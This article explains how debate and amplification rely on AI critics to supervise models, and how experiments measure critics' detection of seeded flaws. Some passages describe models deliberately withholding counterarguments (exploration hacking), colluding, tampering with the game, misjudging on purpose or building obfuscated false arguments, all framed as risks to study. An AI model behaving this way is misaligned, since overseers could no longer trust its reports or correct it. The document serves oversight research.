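# How often language-model critics find seeded flaws, and what makes them adversarial

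## What does debate or amplification need from its critic?

Debate and amplification, both proposed in 2018, are schemes for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. They need a critic, usually another AI model, to point out errors in an answer before a person relies on it. Whether the schemes can work therefore depends partly on how well language models point out errors.

Debate and amplification are needed because of how developers train language models. A person compares answers and marks the better one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. This works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one, but when the answer is a proof thousands of pages long or a large change to a program, a wrong answer that looks right earns the same approval as a right one. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch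 based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

Proponents of debate hope that a person who could never have found an error may still recognise it once somebody points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by difficulty accordingly. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. Other tasks are harder still because their answers can contain flaws too subtle for the person to notice alone, so a second system has to point them out. Its criticism may be wrong, so somebody has to be able to answer it, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point that the person can settle.

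A proposer, which may be a model or a person, gives an answer. A critic, which is a model, looks for errors in that answer. A judge, which is a person or often a weaker model, reads the criticism and decides whether to accept the answer. In practice, the errors that matter are natural flaws, which the author made without being asked to. Experimenters often don't know how many natural flaws a text contains, so many of them plant errors, called seeded flaws, and check whether the critic identifies them. They might change a sign in a proof or break a line of code. Because they know where the seeded flaws are, they can count how many the critic finds, though seeded flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

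### The debate game

In the simplest form of the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and might be told to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". Training pushes each model toward whatever makes it more likely to win. Each model defends its own answer and attacks the other's, but the game is easier to follow with only one answer, which one model defends as proposer and the other attacks as critic.

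*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. The proposer's answer is a large, complex change to a piece of software. The critic objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The critic then picks a single step of that trace, a call to an outside library, and claims that the library does not behave as the proposer says. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version running in production differs from the documented one. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without reading or understanding the change as a whole.

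A debate stays short because it narrows to one disputed step. A full justification of the answer would be a tree of every argument and reply, far more than anyone could read. The debate follows one path through that tree, and if both sides choose their moves well, the path is evidence about the rest. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate professional moves can still count the final score and learn who probably played better.

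The verdict determines both players' rewards. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives the first player, the proposer, an expected payoff of P[V = 1], where V = 1 is a verdict in the proposer's favour. The second player, the critic, gets 1 − P[V = 1]. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the reward is constant-sum, and whatever the proposer gains the critic loses. (Irving and colleagues describe a zero-sum game, which differs only by a constant shift in the payoffs.) A critic that lets a wrong answer through therefore gets no reward.

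### Why honesty should be the best strategy

Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Their clearest example is counting the primes below some very large number. The proposer states a total, then separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, because they have to add up to the total. The critic names a false half, the proposer splits that half in turn, and they repeat this until a single number remains. A range of about a million numbers takes twenty such halvings. The proposer has then made a false statement about the remaining number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

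A critic that picks the correct half at each step always beats a proposer that lied about the total, but it can't beat one that gave the true total, because that proposer never has to defend a false count. The proposer's best opening is therefore to tell the truth. The hope is that training leads both models to honest strategies that form an equilibrium, meaning that neither model could do better by changing only its own strategy.

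The same point can be written in logic. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's yes or no after seeing question q, the proposer's statement x and the critic's reply y. The proposer's answer stands if there exists an x such that, for every y, the judge says yes or, in symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Longer debates add alternations of "there exists" and "for every". With enough rounds and players who play optimally, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who just checks finished answers can settle only questions in the smaller class NP.

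The theorem assumes a perfect critic, so an answer that survives its criticism has survived every possible objection and is good, at least by the judge's standards. A real critic finds only a few of those objections, and an answer that survives them may still be bad. All the measurements of real critics concern how far they fall short of the perfect one.

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could win through any mistaken guess by the judge. A search procedure, not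 a trained model, chose each player's moves, trying 10,000 continuations before each one with full access to the judge. The experiment supports the claim that honesty has an advantage when both players search this thoroughly, but it did not test whether trained models would do so.

### What the argument assumes about the critic

The critic has to try to win. A constant-sum reward encourages this, but a reward shapes a model only during training. A critic that a user merely prompts gets no reward for winning, and models often agree by default with the answer they are shown. Researchers have since used debate in reinforcement learning, where the reward does shape the model. A critic can try to win without objecting to everything. In the original game, each player chooses what to argue for, and both may argue for the same answer, so neither has to lie. Conceding to a sound answer is the behavior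 the theory intends, so the failure to look for is conceding to an unsound one.

Even a critic trained to win can forget how to expose lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, then lose this skill because they no longer encounter lies. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this.

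The critic must also explore enough to find the flaw. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model has tried, so an objection the model never makes is never rewarded. A model may fail to explore by accident, but Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which it deliberately avoids certain highly rewarded moves so that training will not reinforce them. Their example is a debater that leaves out good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. Their case for safety needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, and in 2025 they wrote that they did not know how to get one. One idea they list is to freeze the proposer, continue training the critic against it, and see whether the proposer's reward drops. If it hardly drops, that is evidence against exploration hacking by the proposer. Another is to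 draw many attempts from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much more reward is available.

The critic also must not collude with the proposer. Irving and colleagues reject the idea of making debate friendlier by rewarding both models whenever both are honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could apply, so the two models could earn the shared reward by telling lies that fit together. A constant-sum reward removes this incentive, because one model can gain only what the other loses. This protection fails if a model tampers with the game so that both players always win, a danger Irving and colleagues mentioned in 2018, and it weakens if the models have aims beyond the reward for the current debate. Collusion is a more pressing worry because debates commonly use self-play, in which one set of weights plays both sides. Buhl and colleagues' exploration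 guarantee would address part of the problem, since a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw gives up reward it could have had.

The last assumption is that the judge can check the critic's objection, which limits what a critic can usefully say. People tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debate of a hundred statements may be too long to hold in mind even if each step is simple. Buhl and colleagues argue that the judge's random errors should average out over training, so the danger lies in systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. In their scheme the judge is mostly a model that imitates human judgement, and a developer would have to rule out, among other things, that this model is deliberately misjudging, possibly in collusion with the system in training. In the experiments they reviewed in 2025, debate had an advantage when the debaters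 could see material hidden from the judge, but that advantage had not carried over to cases where the judge knew nearly as much as the debaters.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these requirements interact. The numbers in it are invented for illustration and come from no experiment.

Suppose the proposer can submit either a sound answer or a flawed one. The critic finds the flaw in a flawed answer with probability d, and the judge credits that objection with probability j, so the judge accepts a flawed answer with probability 1 − dj. The critic raises a false objection to a sound answer with probability f, and the judge credits it with probability k, so the judge accepts a sound answer with probability 1 − fk. Both j and k account for the proposer's chance to rebut the critic. A proposer who cares only about acceptance does better with sound answers exactly when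 dj exceeds fk.

| d (finds the flaw) | j (judge credits it) | f (false objection) | k (judge credits it) | Flawed answer accepted | Sound answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 52% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 84% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44% | 68% |

With the critic in the top row, honesty raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 36 percentage points. If the critic's detection rate falls to 0.2, that advantage shrinks to 4 points. If the judge also believes false objections at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the flawed answer is accepted 84% of the time and the sound one 82%. Training with this critic and judge would therefore teach the proposer to cheat, even if everyone followed the rules faithfully.

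A weak critic is thus tolerable if the judge is good at dismissing false objections. With f = 0.3, j = 0.8 and k = 0.4, any detection rate above 0.15 keeps honesty ahead; at k = 0.6 the threshold is 0.225. The critic in the bottom row has been persuaded to object far more often. It finds more flaws than the critic in the top row, 0.7 against 0.6, but it also attacks 80% of sound answers, and the advantage of honesty falls from 36 points to 24. The number of objections is therefore a poor measure of a critic unless we also know how many are true. A constant-sum reward does not by itself prevent excessive objections. On a sound answer, the critic earns fk by inventing objections and nothing by conceding, so the reward pushes f up until the judge or the proposer's rebuttals bring k down.

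The model is a simplification in which each answer gets at most one objection, false objections never defeat flawed answers, and flawed answers take as much effort to produce as sound ones. If flawed answers take less effort, dj must exceed fk by some margin for honesty to be the better strategy.

### Amplification and the errors that survive

Amplification trains a model without relying on a contest. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from a person who cannot answer a hard question but can break it into easier ones. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask which serves riders better, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of a model answer these sub-questions, and the person combines the results. This team does better than one copy alone, so the model trains on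 the team's answers and learns to give them directly. The improved model then takes over the sub-questions, the team becomes stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples to learn the decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions to learn the tasks themselves. The experiments did not test whether people can split up messy real problems. Accuracy at each level of the recursion was slightly lower than at the level below, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers underneath.

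In standard amplification, whoever combines the sub-answers has to check them. Irving and colleagues suggest bringing amplification and debate closer together by training the part of the system that asks sub-questions to work against the part that answers them, so that it exposes inconsistencies. This would add a critic to amplification, and a second illustrative calculation indicates how good that critic would have to be.

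Suppose a question breaks into 20 sub-answers, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and one wrong sub-answer spoils the result. Without a critic, the result is wrong about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a critic catches half of the errors, a respectable rate on many tasks, and somebody corrects them, each sub-answer is still wrong 2.5% of the time and the result about 40% of the time. If the critic catches 90% of the errors, the result is wrong about 10% of the time. With 100 sub-answers, that same critic lets at least one error through 39% of the time.

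Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so errors would cluster, and more questions would be error-free than the formula implies by assuming independence. But that assumption may also overstate how many errors the critic catches, because a critic built from the same model may share its blind spots and miss whole clusters. Any errors it misses go into the next round of training as though they were correct.

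### When a willing critic cannot find the flaw

The prime-counting example relied on a strong, unstated requirement. At each step, the critic had to know which half of the range contained the false count, not only that the total was wrong.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played all the roles in a debate, the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

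Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number whose large prime factors nobody has found. The honest debater says the number has factors, and supports this with a test that identifies composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits the claim in two: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above X. One of these must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know on which side of X a factor lies, and anyone who could answer that reliably for every X could find the factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. So the honest debater can only reply that one of the two statements is wrong, without saying which. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step in the proof that the test works is wrong, without saying which step.

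Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that the test is far easier to verify than the factoring. They were more troubled by their physics debates. For every physics question they had been studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones. Doing so takes no special insight. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then does the same for the sub-claim. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a set of plausible but false premises from which the false answer follows easily.

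An honest argument and a dishonest one look much the same to the judge. Each is long, and one debater says that errors are unlikely while the other says there is surely one somewhere. Any step the judge inspects is correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano laid out one honest argument as a tree, which already had some 30 claims when it was less than half expanded. The biggest disagreement at any end point was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater at such points, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

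In the earlier calculation, obfuscation lowers d however strong the critic's incentive to win. The judge cannot compensate by crediting vague objections, because a judge who accepts "there is an error in here somewhere" from an honest critic must also accept it from a dishonest one, so j and k rise together. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments short enough, or robust enough, that a search of random steps would find a flaw if there was one. They expected the same limit for amplification, where a decomposition can contain sub-questions the model cannot answer.

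In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first circulated in 2025, the critic, called the estimator, assigns a probability to each of the proposer's sub-claims and does not have to find the flaw. The proposer must then pick one sub-claim and say whether its estimate is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the error, the proposer cannot identify a wrong estimate, and the estimator wins. The estimator needs computing effort comparable to the proposer's. The protocol also requires that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims not overturn the conclusion, a condition called stability. A true answer with no stable argument behind it loses, so the protocol errs toward rejection. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over questions, for an estimator that adapts to the particular prover it faces. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects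 an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

A proof that such an estimator exists does not show that training will produce one. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train one using Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without improving, and the prover barely changed. The models were weak, the debates were shallow, and the experiment included no obfuscated arguments. The result therefore suggests that the estimator may be hard to train, but it does not test the protocol's central promise of resisting such arguments.

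*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic again need not know which sub-claim is false; it samples one at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Suppose a claim stands if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and the proposer says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least one sixth of all the papers are misreported, and a critic who picks at random from the two thirds has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one. If the proposer instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper would overturn it, and random sampling would rarely find that paper. The protocol lets the critic show that such an argument is too sensitive, and the proposer then loses. An argument in which every step must hold, like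 the 20 sub-answers above, is the most sensitive kind.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If d now stands for the number of levels a debate descends, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ per run. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 independent runs would catch the false answer 99% of the time. Exhaustively checking 99 sub-claims at each level would take 970,299 runs. On each individual question, honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate provides. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only question the human judge, without access to how the judge reaches an answer, needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find the flaw, so the number cannot be reduced much further.

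## How is a critic's detection rate measured?

The calculation above assumed values for d, the probability that a critic finds a flaw, and f, the probability that it objects to a sound answer. Experimenters estimate d from the share of seeded flaws that the critic names, and f from how often it claims an error in clean copies of the same material. Their design choices can change the result by 30 percentage points, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the experiment was designed.

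### Planting the flaw

The original material has to be sound, or the critic may get no credit for reporting a real error that was already there. It should also be new to the critic, which may otherwise have memorized the original text. So in *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used papers from ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, that first appeared online after January 2025. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond Imitation* that a critic with web access could still cheat by finding the original and comparing the two versions.

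A person or a model then inserts the flaw. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and asked them to check that a critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The programmers also described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, which gave later raters a description to compare critiques with.

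Inserting flaws takes less work when a language model does it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had models edit astrophysics and machine-learning preprints. One preprint reported a speed-up of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The model changed the 4 to a 6, which contradicts the stated speed-up because going from 13 hours to 6 minutes is a speed-up of only 130 times. A program accepted an edit only if the replaced passage occurred exactly once, the citation keys were unchanged and the document still compiled.

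A program like that can confirm that the text has changed, but not that the change is an error. Xi and colleagues had machine-learning researchers check 59 errors written by each of two models. The researchers accepted as errors 90% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. Most of the rest restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already had. If a tenth of the seeded errors aren't real, a critic that finds every real one still scores only 90%.

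Experimenters may also remove flaws that are too easy to find. Xi and colleagues asked each model that inserted errors to discard its own easy ones and then search the altered papers, and they removed any errors it found. About 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, which had inserted none of the errors, then located 39.3% of Gemini's errors in the final set and 28.3% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 may write subtler errors or may just have filtered more strictly; the design can't separate the two. These rates cover only the errors left after filtering, and would probably have been higher on the full set.

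A model can still find flaws that survived a filter. GPT-5 later located 31% of the errors that its own search had missed, when it was given ten guesses and scored more leniently.

The mix of flaws also affects the measured detection rate. Teo and colleagues mapped how the claims and evidence in each paper support one another, then planted contradictions at different distances from the main claims. Their reviewing system, with four reviews per paper, caught 73% of the contradictions in main claims and 15% of those five steps away. Changing the proportions could produce almost any average between those figures. Severity labels are only a partial guide to difficulty. In the machine-learning preprints that Zubeldia and colleagues used, critics caught 71% of the "subtle" general errors, which included typos, and 45% of the "clear" ones, such as a method that did not match the results.

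### Running the critic

An experimenter can ask the critic for an ordinary review, ask it specifically to look for errors, or tell it that an error exists. Xi and colleagues asked the critic to look for errors, citing earlier work by Liu and Shah on 13 papers with planted flaws. In that work, GPT-4 did poorly when asked for a review but better when asked to look for errors. Teo and colleagues asked for a review because they wanted to know what a reviewing system would catch in normal use.

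Telling the critic that an error exists should raise its detection rate, because the critic only has to decide where to object, not whether to, and a wild guess carries no penalty. But the same instruction would be false on a clean copy, so the experiment can't produce a meaningful false-positive rate to go with the detection rate. Nobody could honestly give a critic this hint in practice either, since they want to find out whether the answer has an error.

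A critic's detection rate depends heavily on how many errors it may list. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to contain invented problems. In the study by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5's rate was 9.0% counting only its top candidate and 39.1% counting its top ten. Repeated attempts also raise the rate. The system of Teo and colleagues caught 28.3% of all contradictions with one review and 41.0% with four, where a hit in any of the four counted. However, somebody has to read the extra claims. If a paper contains one seeded flaw and the critic lists ten candidates in different places, at least nine of them are something else, and the detection rate doesn't measure whether those are true.

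### Matching the critique to the flaw

Once the critic has answered, a person or another model must decide whether the critique names the planted flaw. This can be difficult. Teo and colleagues planted one contradiction by removing from an equation a scaling parameter that the paper said it had. They also had an outline of the unaltered paper, which included the objection that using a single such parameter seemed arbitrary. GPT-4.1, acting as matcher, counted this objection as catching the omission. OpenAI's o3 model did not, reasoning that the objection assumed the parameter was there.

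Teo and colleagues tested possible matchers on reviews of unaltered papers, for which the right answer is always no. o3 was correct on these 99.9% of the time. They also hand-picked 50 reviews that had caught a contradiction, and o3 credited these only 86.8% of the time. If those 50 are typical, the measured rate of 28.3% corresponds to a true rate of about 32.5%.

Other matchers tend to credit too many detections. Zubeldia and colleagues used a majority vote of three models from different companies, whose votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. One of the researchers judged the same 132 cases from one paper without seeing the panel's votes, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the panel's detection rate for that paper was 34.8% and the researcher's was 31.1%. The team also tested whether the panel's models favoured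 critics from their own companies, and found no sign of it.

Xi and colleagues counted a hit if the passage quoted by the critic overlapped enough with a passage affected by the error, or if a model judged that the two corresponded. This method agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. The 253 exclude another 32 cases on which the annotators disagreed with each other, which were presumably the hardest to judge. Overlap also tests only location, so a critic could score a hit by quoting the right sentence but objecting to it for the wrong reason.

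Judging whether an objection to a clean copy is false is even harder, because there is no planted flaw to check it against. Zubeldia and colleagues used models to judge general objections to clean preprints. The models' votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, and nobody checked their decisions by hand. McAleese and colleagues found that people also agreed more about whether a critique included a specified bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. Published false-positive rates are therefore less reliable than the detection rates reported with them.

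### The formulas

Suppose each item has at most one flaw. Let TP (true positives) be the number of seeded items in which the critic names the flaw, and FN (false negatives) the number in which it does not. Let FP (false positives) be the number of clean items in which the critic claims an error, and TN (true negatives) the number in which it claims none. Then:

- detection rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN)
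- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

Precision is the share of the critic's flags that are correct. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low, but it does not count sound items correctly left unflagged. Macro-F1 does count them, because it averages the F1 for spotting flawed items with the F1 for recognising sound ones.

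Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate differently, as the share of a critic's flags on clean copies that their adjudicators judged clearly false. One system raised 106 flags on 15 clean preprints and had a rate of 2.8%, or three false flags. If each fell in a different preprint, 20% of the clean items drew a false objection, and f would be estimated by that figure rather than the 2.8%.

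### Two critics compared

Suppose two critics each examine 100 seeded and 100 clean items. Critic A finds 70 of the flaws and flags 50 of the clean items, while Critic B finds 45 flaws and flags 5 clean items. The last column of the table adds a useless critic that objects to every passage of every item and is therefore credited with finding every flaw.

| | Critic A | Critic B | Objects to everything |
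|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 45% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Precision, half of items flawed | 58% | 90% | 50% |
| F1, half of items flawed | 64% | 60% | 67% |
| Macro-F1, half of items flawed | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Precision, one item in ten flawed | 13% | 50% | 10% |

The useless critic scores highest on both detection rate (recall) and F1, followed by A and then B. On macro-F1, the order is reversed. A study that reports only recall or F1 on a balanced set can therefore overrate a critic that flags flaws indiscriminately.

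The bottom row shows the effect of the base rate, the share of items that are flawed. Experimenters often set it to one half, but in practice it may be far lower. In 1,000 items of which 100 are flawed, A finds 70 flaws and wrongly flags 450 of the 900 sound items, so about 13% of its 520 flags are right. B finds 45 flaws and wrongly flags 45 sound items, so half of its flags are right. If a share π of items is flawed, precision is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). Precision and F1 therefore change with the base rate, while detection and false-positive rates stay the same if the items are otherwise alike.

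The comparison is different for debate because the proposer's gain from honesty, dj − fk, doesn't depend on the base rate. With the earlier values of j = 0.8 and k = 0.4, the gain is 36 percentage points with critic A and 34 with critic B. The two are therefore nearly equal in training, even though a person who had to check every flag would soon stop using A. If k rises to 0.6, the gain falls to 26 points with A and 33 with B.

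All these figures have sampling error. A critic that finds 30 flaws in 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 40% by Wilson's method. B's 5 false alarms in 100 have an interval of about 2% to 11%, and that range has a large effect on precision when flaws are rare. If one item in ten is flawed, B's precision could be anywhere from about 31% to 70%. Clean copies should therefore get as much of the budget as seeded ones. Several flaws in one document also provide less information than the same number in separate documents, because they share its subject and difficulty. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore compute their intervals by resampling whole papers.

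### Verdict, location and the judge's decision

A critic's verdict is its yes or no on the whole item, and it can be right by accident. Critic A named the flaw in 70% of the seeded items and missed it in the other 30. If it objects falsely to those 30 as often as it does to clean items, it will reject 15 of them, which brings its correct verdicts on seeded items to 85%. A study that scores verdicts will report 85%. For debate and amplification, the relevant figure is 70%, because a judge can't check an objection that points at the wrong thing, and nobody can repair a sub-answer without knowing what is wrong with it.

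Yes-or-no verdicts can also miss flaws that written critiques catch. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A poor score on a yes-or-no test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't find the flaw when it has to write out what is wrong.

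The judge's verdict after reading the critique has to be measured separately, because it depends on d, j, k and how well the judge would have done alone. An experimenter has to measure it with and without the critique, on both sound and flawed answers. McAleese and colleagues did something close to this when they asked programmers which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem was correct. Critiques did not significantly help the programmers, apparently because the critic could not spot the bugs in the wrong solutions. Critics did well on inserted bugs elsewhere in the same study, so a good detection rate on one set of flaws doesn't guarantee better decisions on another.

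### Do seeded rates predict natural ones?

Experimenters know only about the natural flaws that somebody has already found, and these are not a fair sample. McAleese and colleagues found that natural bugs raters had caught earlier were less severe and easier for people to spot than inserted bugs. Their comparison did not include natural bugs that nobody had caught.

Inserted flaws can differ from the errors authors make themselves. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions planted by Teo and colleagues did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A more basic problem is that an edit usually changes one passage and leaves the rest of the document as it was. A critic can detect the 13-hour example by arithmetic, without any knowledge of astrophysics. An author who believes something false tends to repeat it consistently,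 which leaves no contradiction to find. Xi and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the model alter several passages to plant one error.

The "clean" copy may also contain unknown errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that for most systems, fewer than a tenth of the flags on unaltered preprints were clearly false; adjudicators either confirmed the rest as real issues or could not decide. Counting every flag on a clean copy as a false alarm would therefore badly overstate f. Unknown errors can also lower the measured detection rate if a critic can report only a limited number of flaws and reports these errors instead of the seeded ones.

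The most direct comparison of natural and planted errors is by Teo and colleagues, who ran the same reviewing system on 211 papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of an error. It identified the author's stated reason in 16.1% of them, or 26.1% if a similar complaint counted. On planted contradictions, it scored 28.3% with one review and 41.0% with four. This suggests that natural errors are harder to find, but the two sets differ in other ways. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, whereas the papers with planted errors came from AI conferences. Some authors' explanations were also vague. One author blamed "a flaw in Lemma 9", and a review that questioned the proof of Lemma 9 did not count as an exact match. On the 31 withdrawn computer-science papers, the rate including similar complaints was 35.5%, with an interval of about 21% to 53%, which is compatible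 with no gap between natural and planted errors.

The evidence is mixed on whether a seeded test can rank critics correctly even if it gets their absolute rates wrong. The system that came first on planted contradictions also came first on withdrawn papers. Three others all scored about 6% on the contradictions, within a point of one another, but ranged from 5% to 18% on the looser score for withdrawn papers. In the code study by McAleese and colleagues, a search for longer and better critiques generally improved results on both inserted and natural bugs. Seeded rates are least trustworthy for critics trained on seeded flaws. In the same study, a critic trained mostly on inserted bugs did relatively better on those than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

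Better evidence would come from running many critics on seeded and natural flaws in the same field, with the same prompt, limit on claims and matching rule. The natural flaws should be found without relying on a reader to notice them, such as through a hidden test that a program fails or a formal checker that rejects a proof. If seeded rates are informative, they should predict each critic's rate on natural flaws of the same type, even for critics and documents that weren't used to design the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a seeded rate of 40% and a natural rate of 30%, the study would need about 350 independent flaws of each kind.

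## How often do critics built to help human judges find seeded flaws?

Three studies have measured critics meant for supervising AI: one on summaries, one on code, and one on long solutions to expert-level questions. OpenAI researchers carried out the first two, in 2022 and 2024, with models that are now several generations old. The rates in those two studies are out of date, but later studies still use many of their methods.

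### Summaries written to mislead

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3-style models on tens of thousands of human examples to criticise summaries. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a passage. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, and the answer given was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story actually takes place in the video game Minecraft.

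For the main test, contractors wrote an honest summary of a passage and a misleading one. The flaw in the misleading summary had to be clear once pointed out, but slow to find. The writer recorded the intended criticisms, usually just one. Other contractors, who had not seen the passage, then listed every fault they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques by the model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was. The writer of the misleading summary then checked whether each list included the intended criticism.

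Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, each with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%, but these figures give 67%.) Standard errors of that size would be typical of 80 to 100 summaries per condition. They mean the improvement could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points, so the critiques probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

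Both figures are detection rates for readers, and the critic's own rate could be higher or lower. If the critiques never distracted a reader from a flaw, they exposed about a quarter of the flaws that readers would otherwise have missed, since (45 − 27) / (100 − 27) is 25%. This 25% is the product dj from the earlier calculation for those otherwise missed flaws, because the critic had to name the flaw and the reader had to believe it. The 27% is also easy to improve on, since Saunders and colleagues had told readers to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

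The critic produced a critique even when a summary was perfect, so an objection from it was not evidence of a flaw. Readers' own criticisms seem to have stayed about as accurate despite this. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted readers' criticisms valid, against 73% of unassisted readers', while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 without assistance to 0.96 with it. Assisted readers found fault with 78% of the summaries written by the model itself, and unassisted readers with 54%. Those summaries had no intended flaws to check the criticisms against, and across the experiment most of the extra criticisms concerned minor faults.

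### Errors a model can detect but does not state

A critic might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues tested this by training the same model to write answers, to judge whether an answer has a flaw, and to write critiques. They then put the three abilities on one scale by using each to choose between two answers to the same question:

- Generation: take the first answer.
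- Discrimination: take the answer that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
- Critique: have the model criticise both answers, ask a person how serious each criticism is, and take the answer with the less serious one.

The chosen answer was compared with an ordinary answer from the same model. Another ordinary answer would win 50% of these comparisons by definition. A perfect chooser wins only 75%, because half the time it picks the answer it is being compared with, which counts as half a win.

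On summaries, choosing answers by discrimination gave better results than choosing them by critique, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest of five models to the largest. The same gap appeared on a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a formula. But critique did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap on summaries is more striking because the comparison gives critique an advantage: a person throws out the bad criticisms, while nobody corrects the discriminator. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not put into their critiques.

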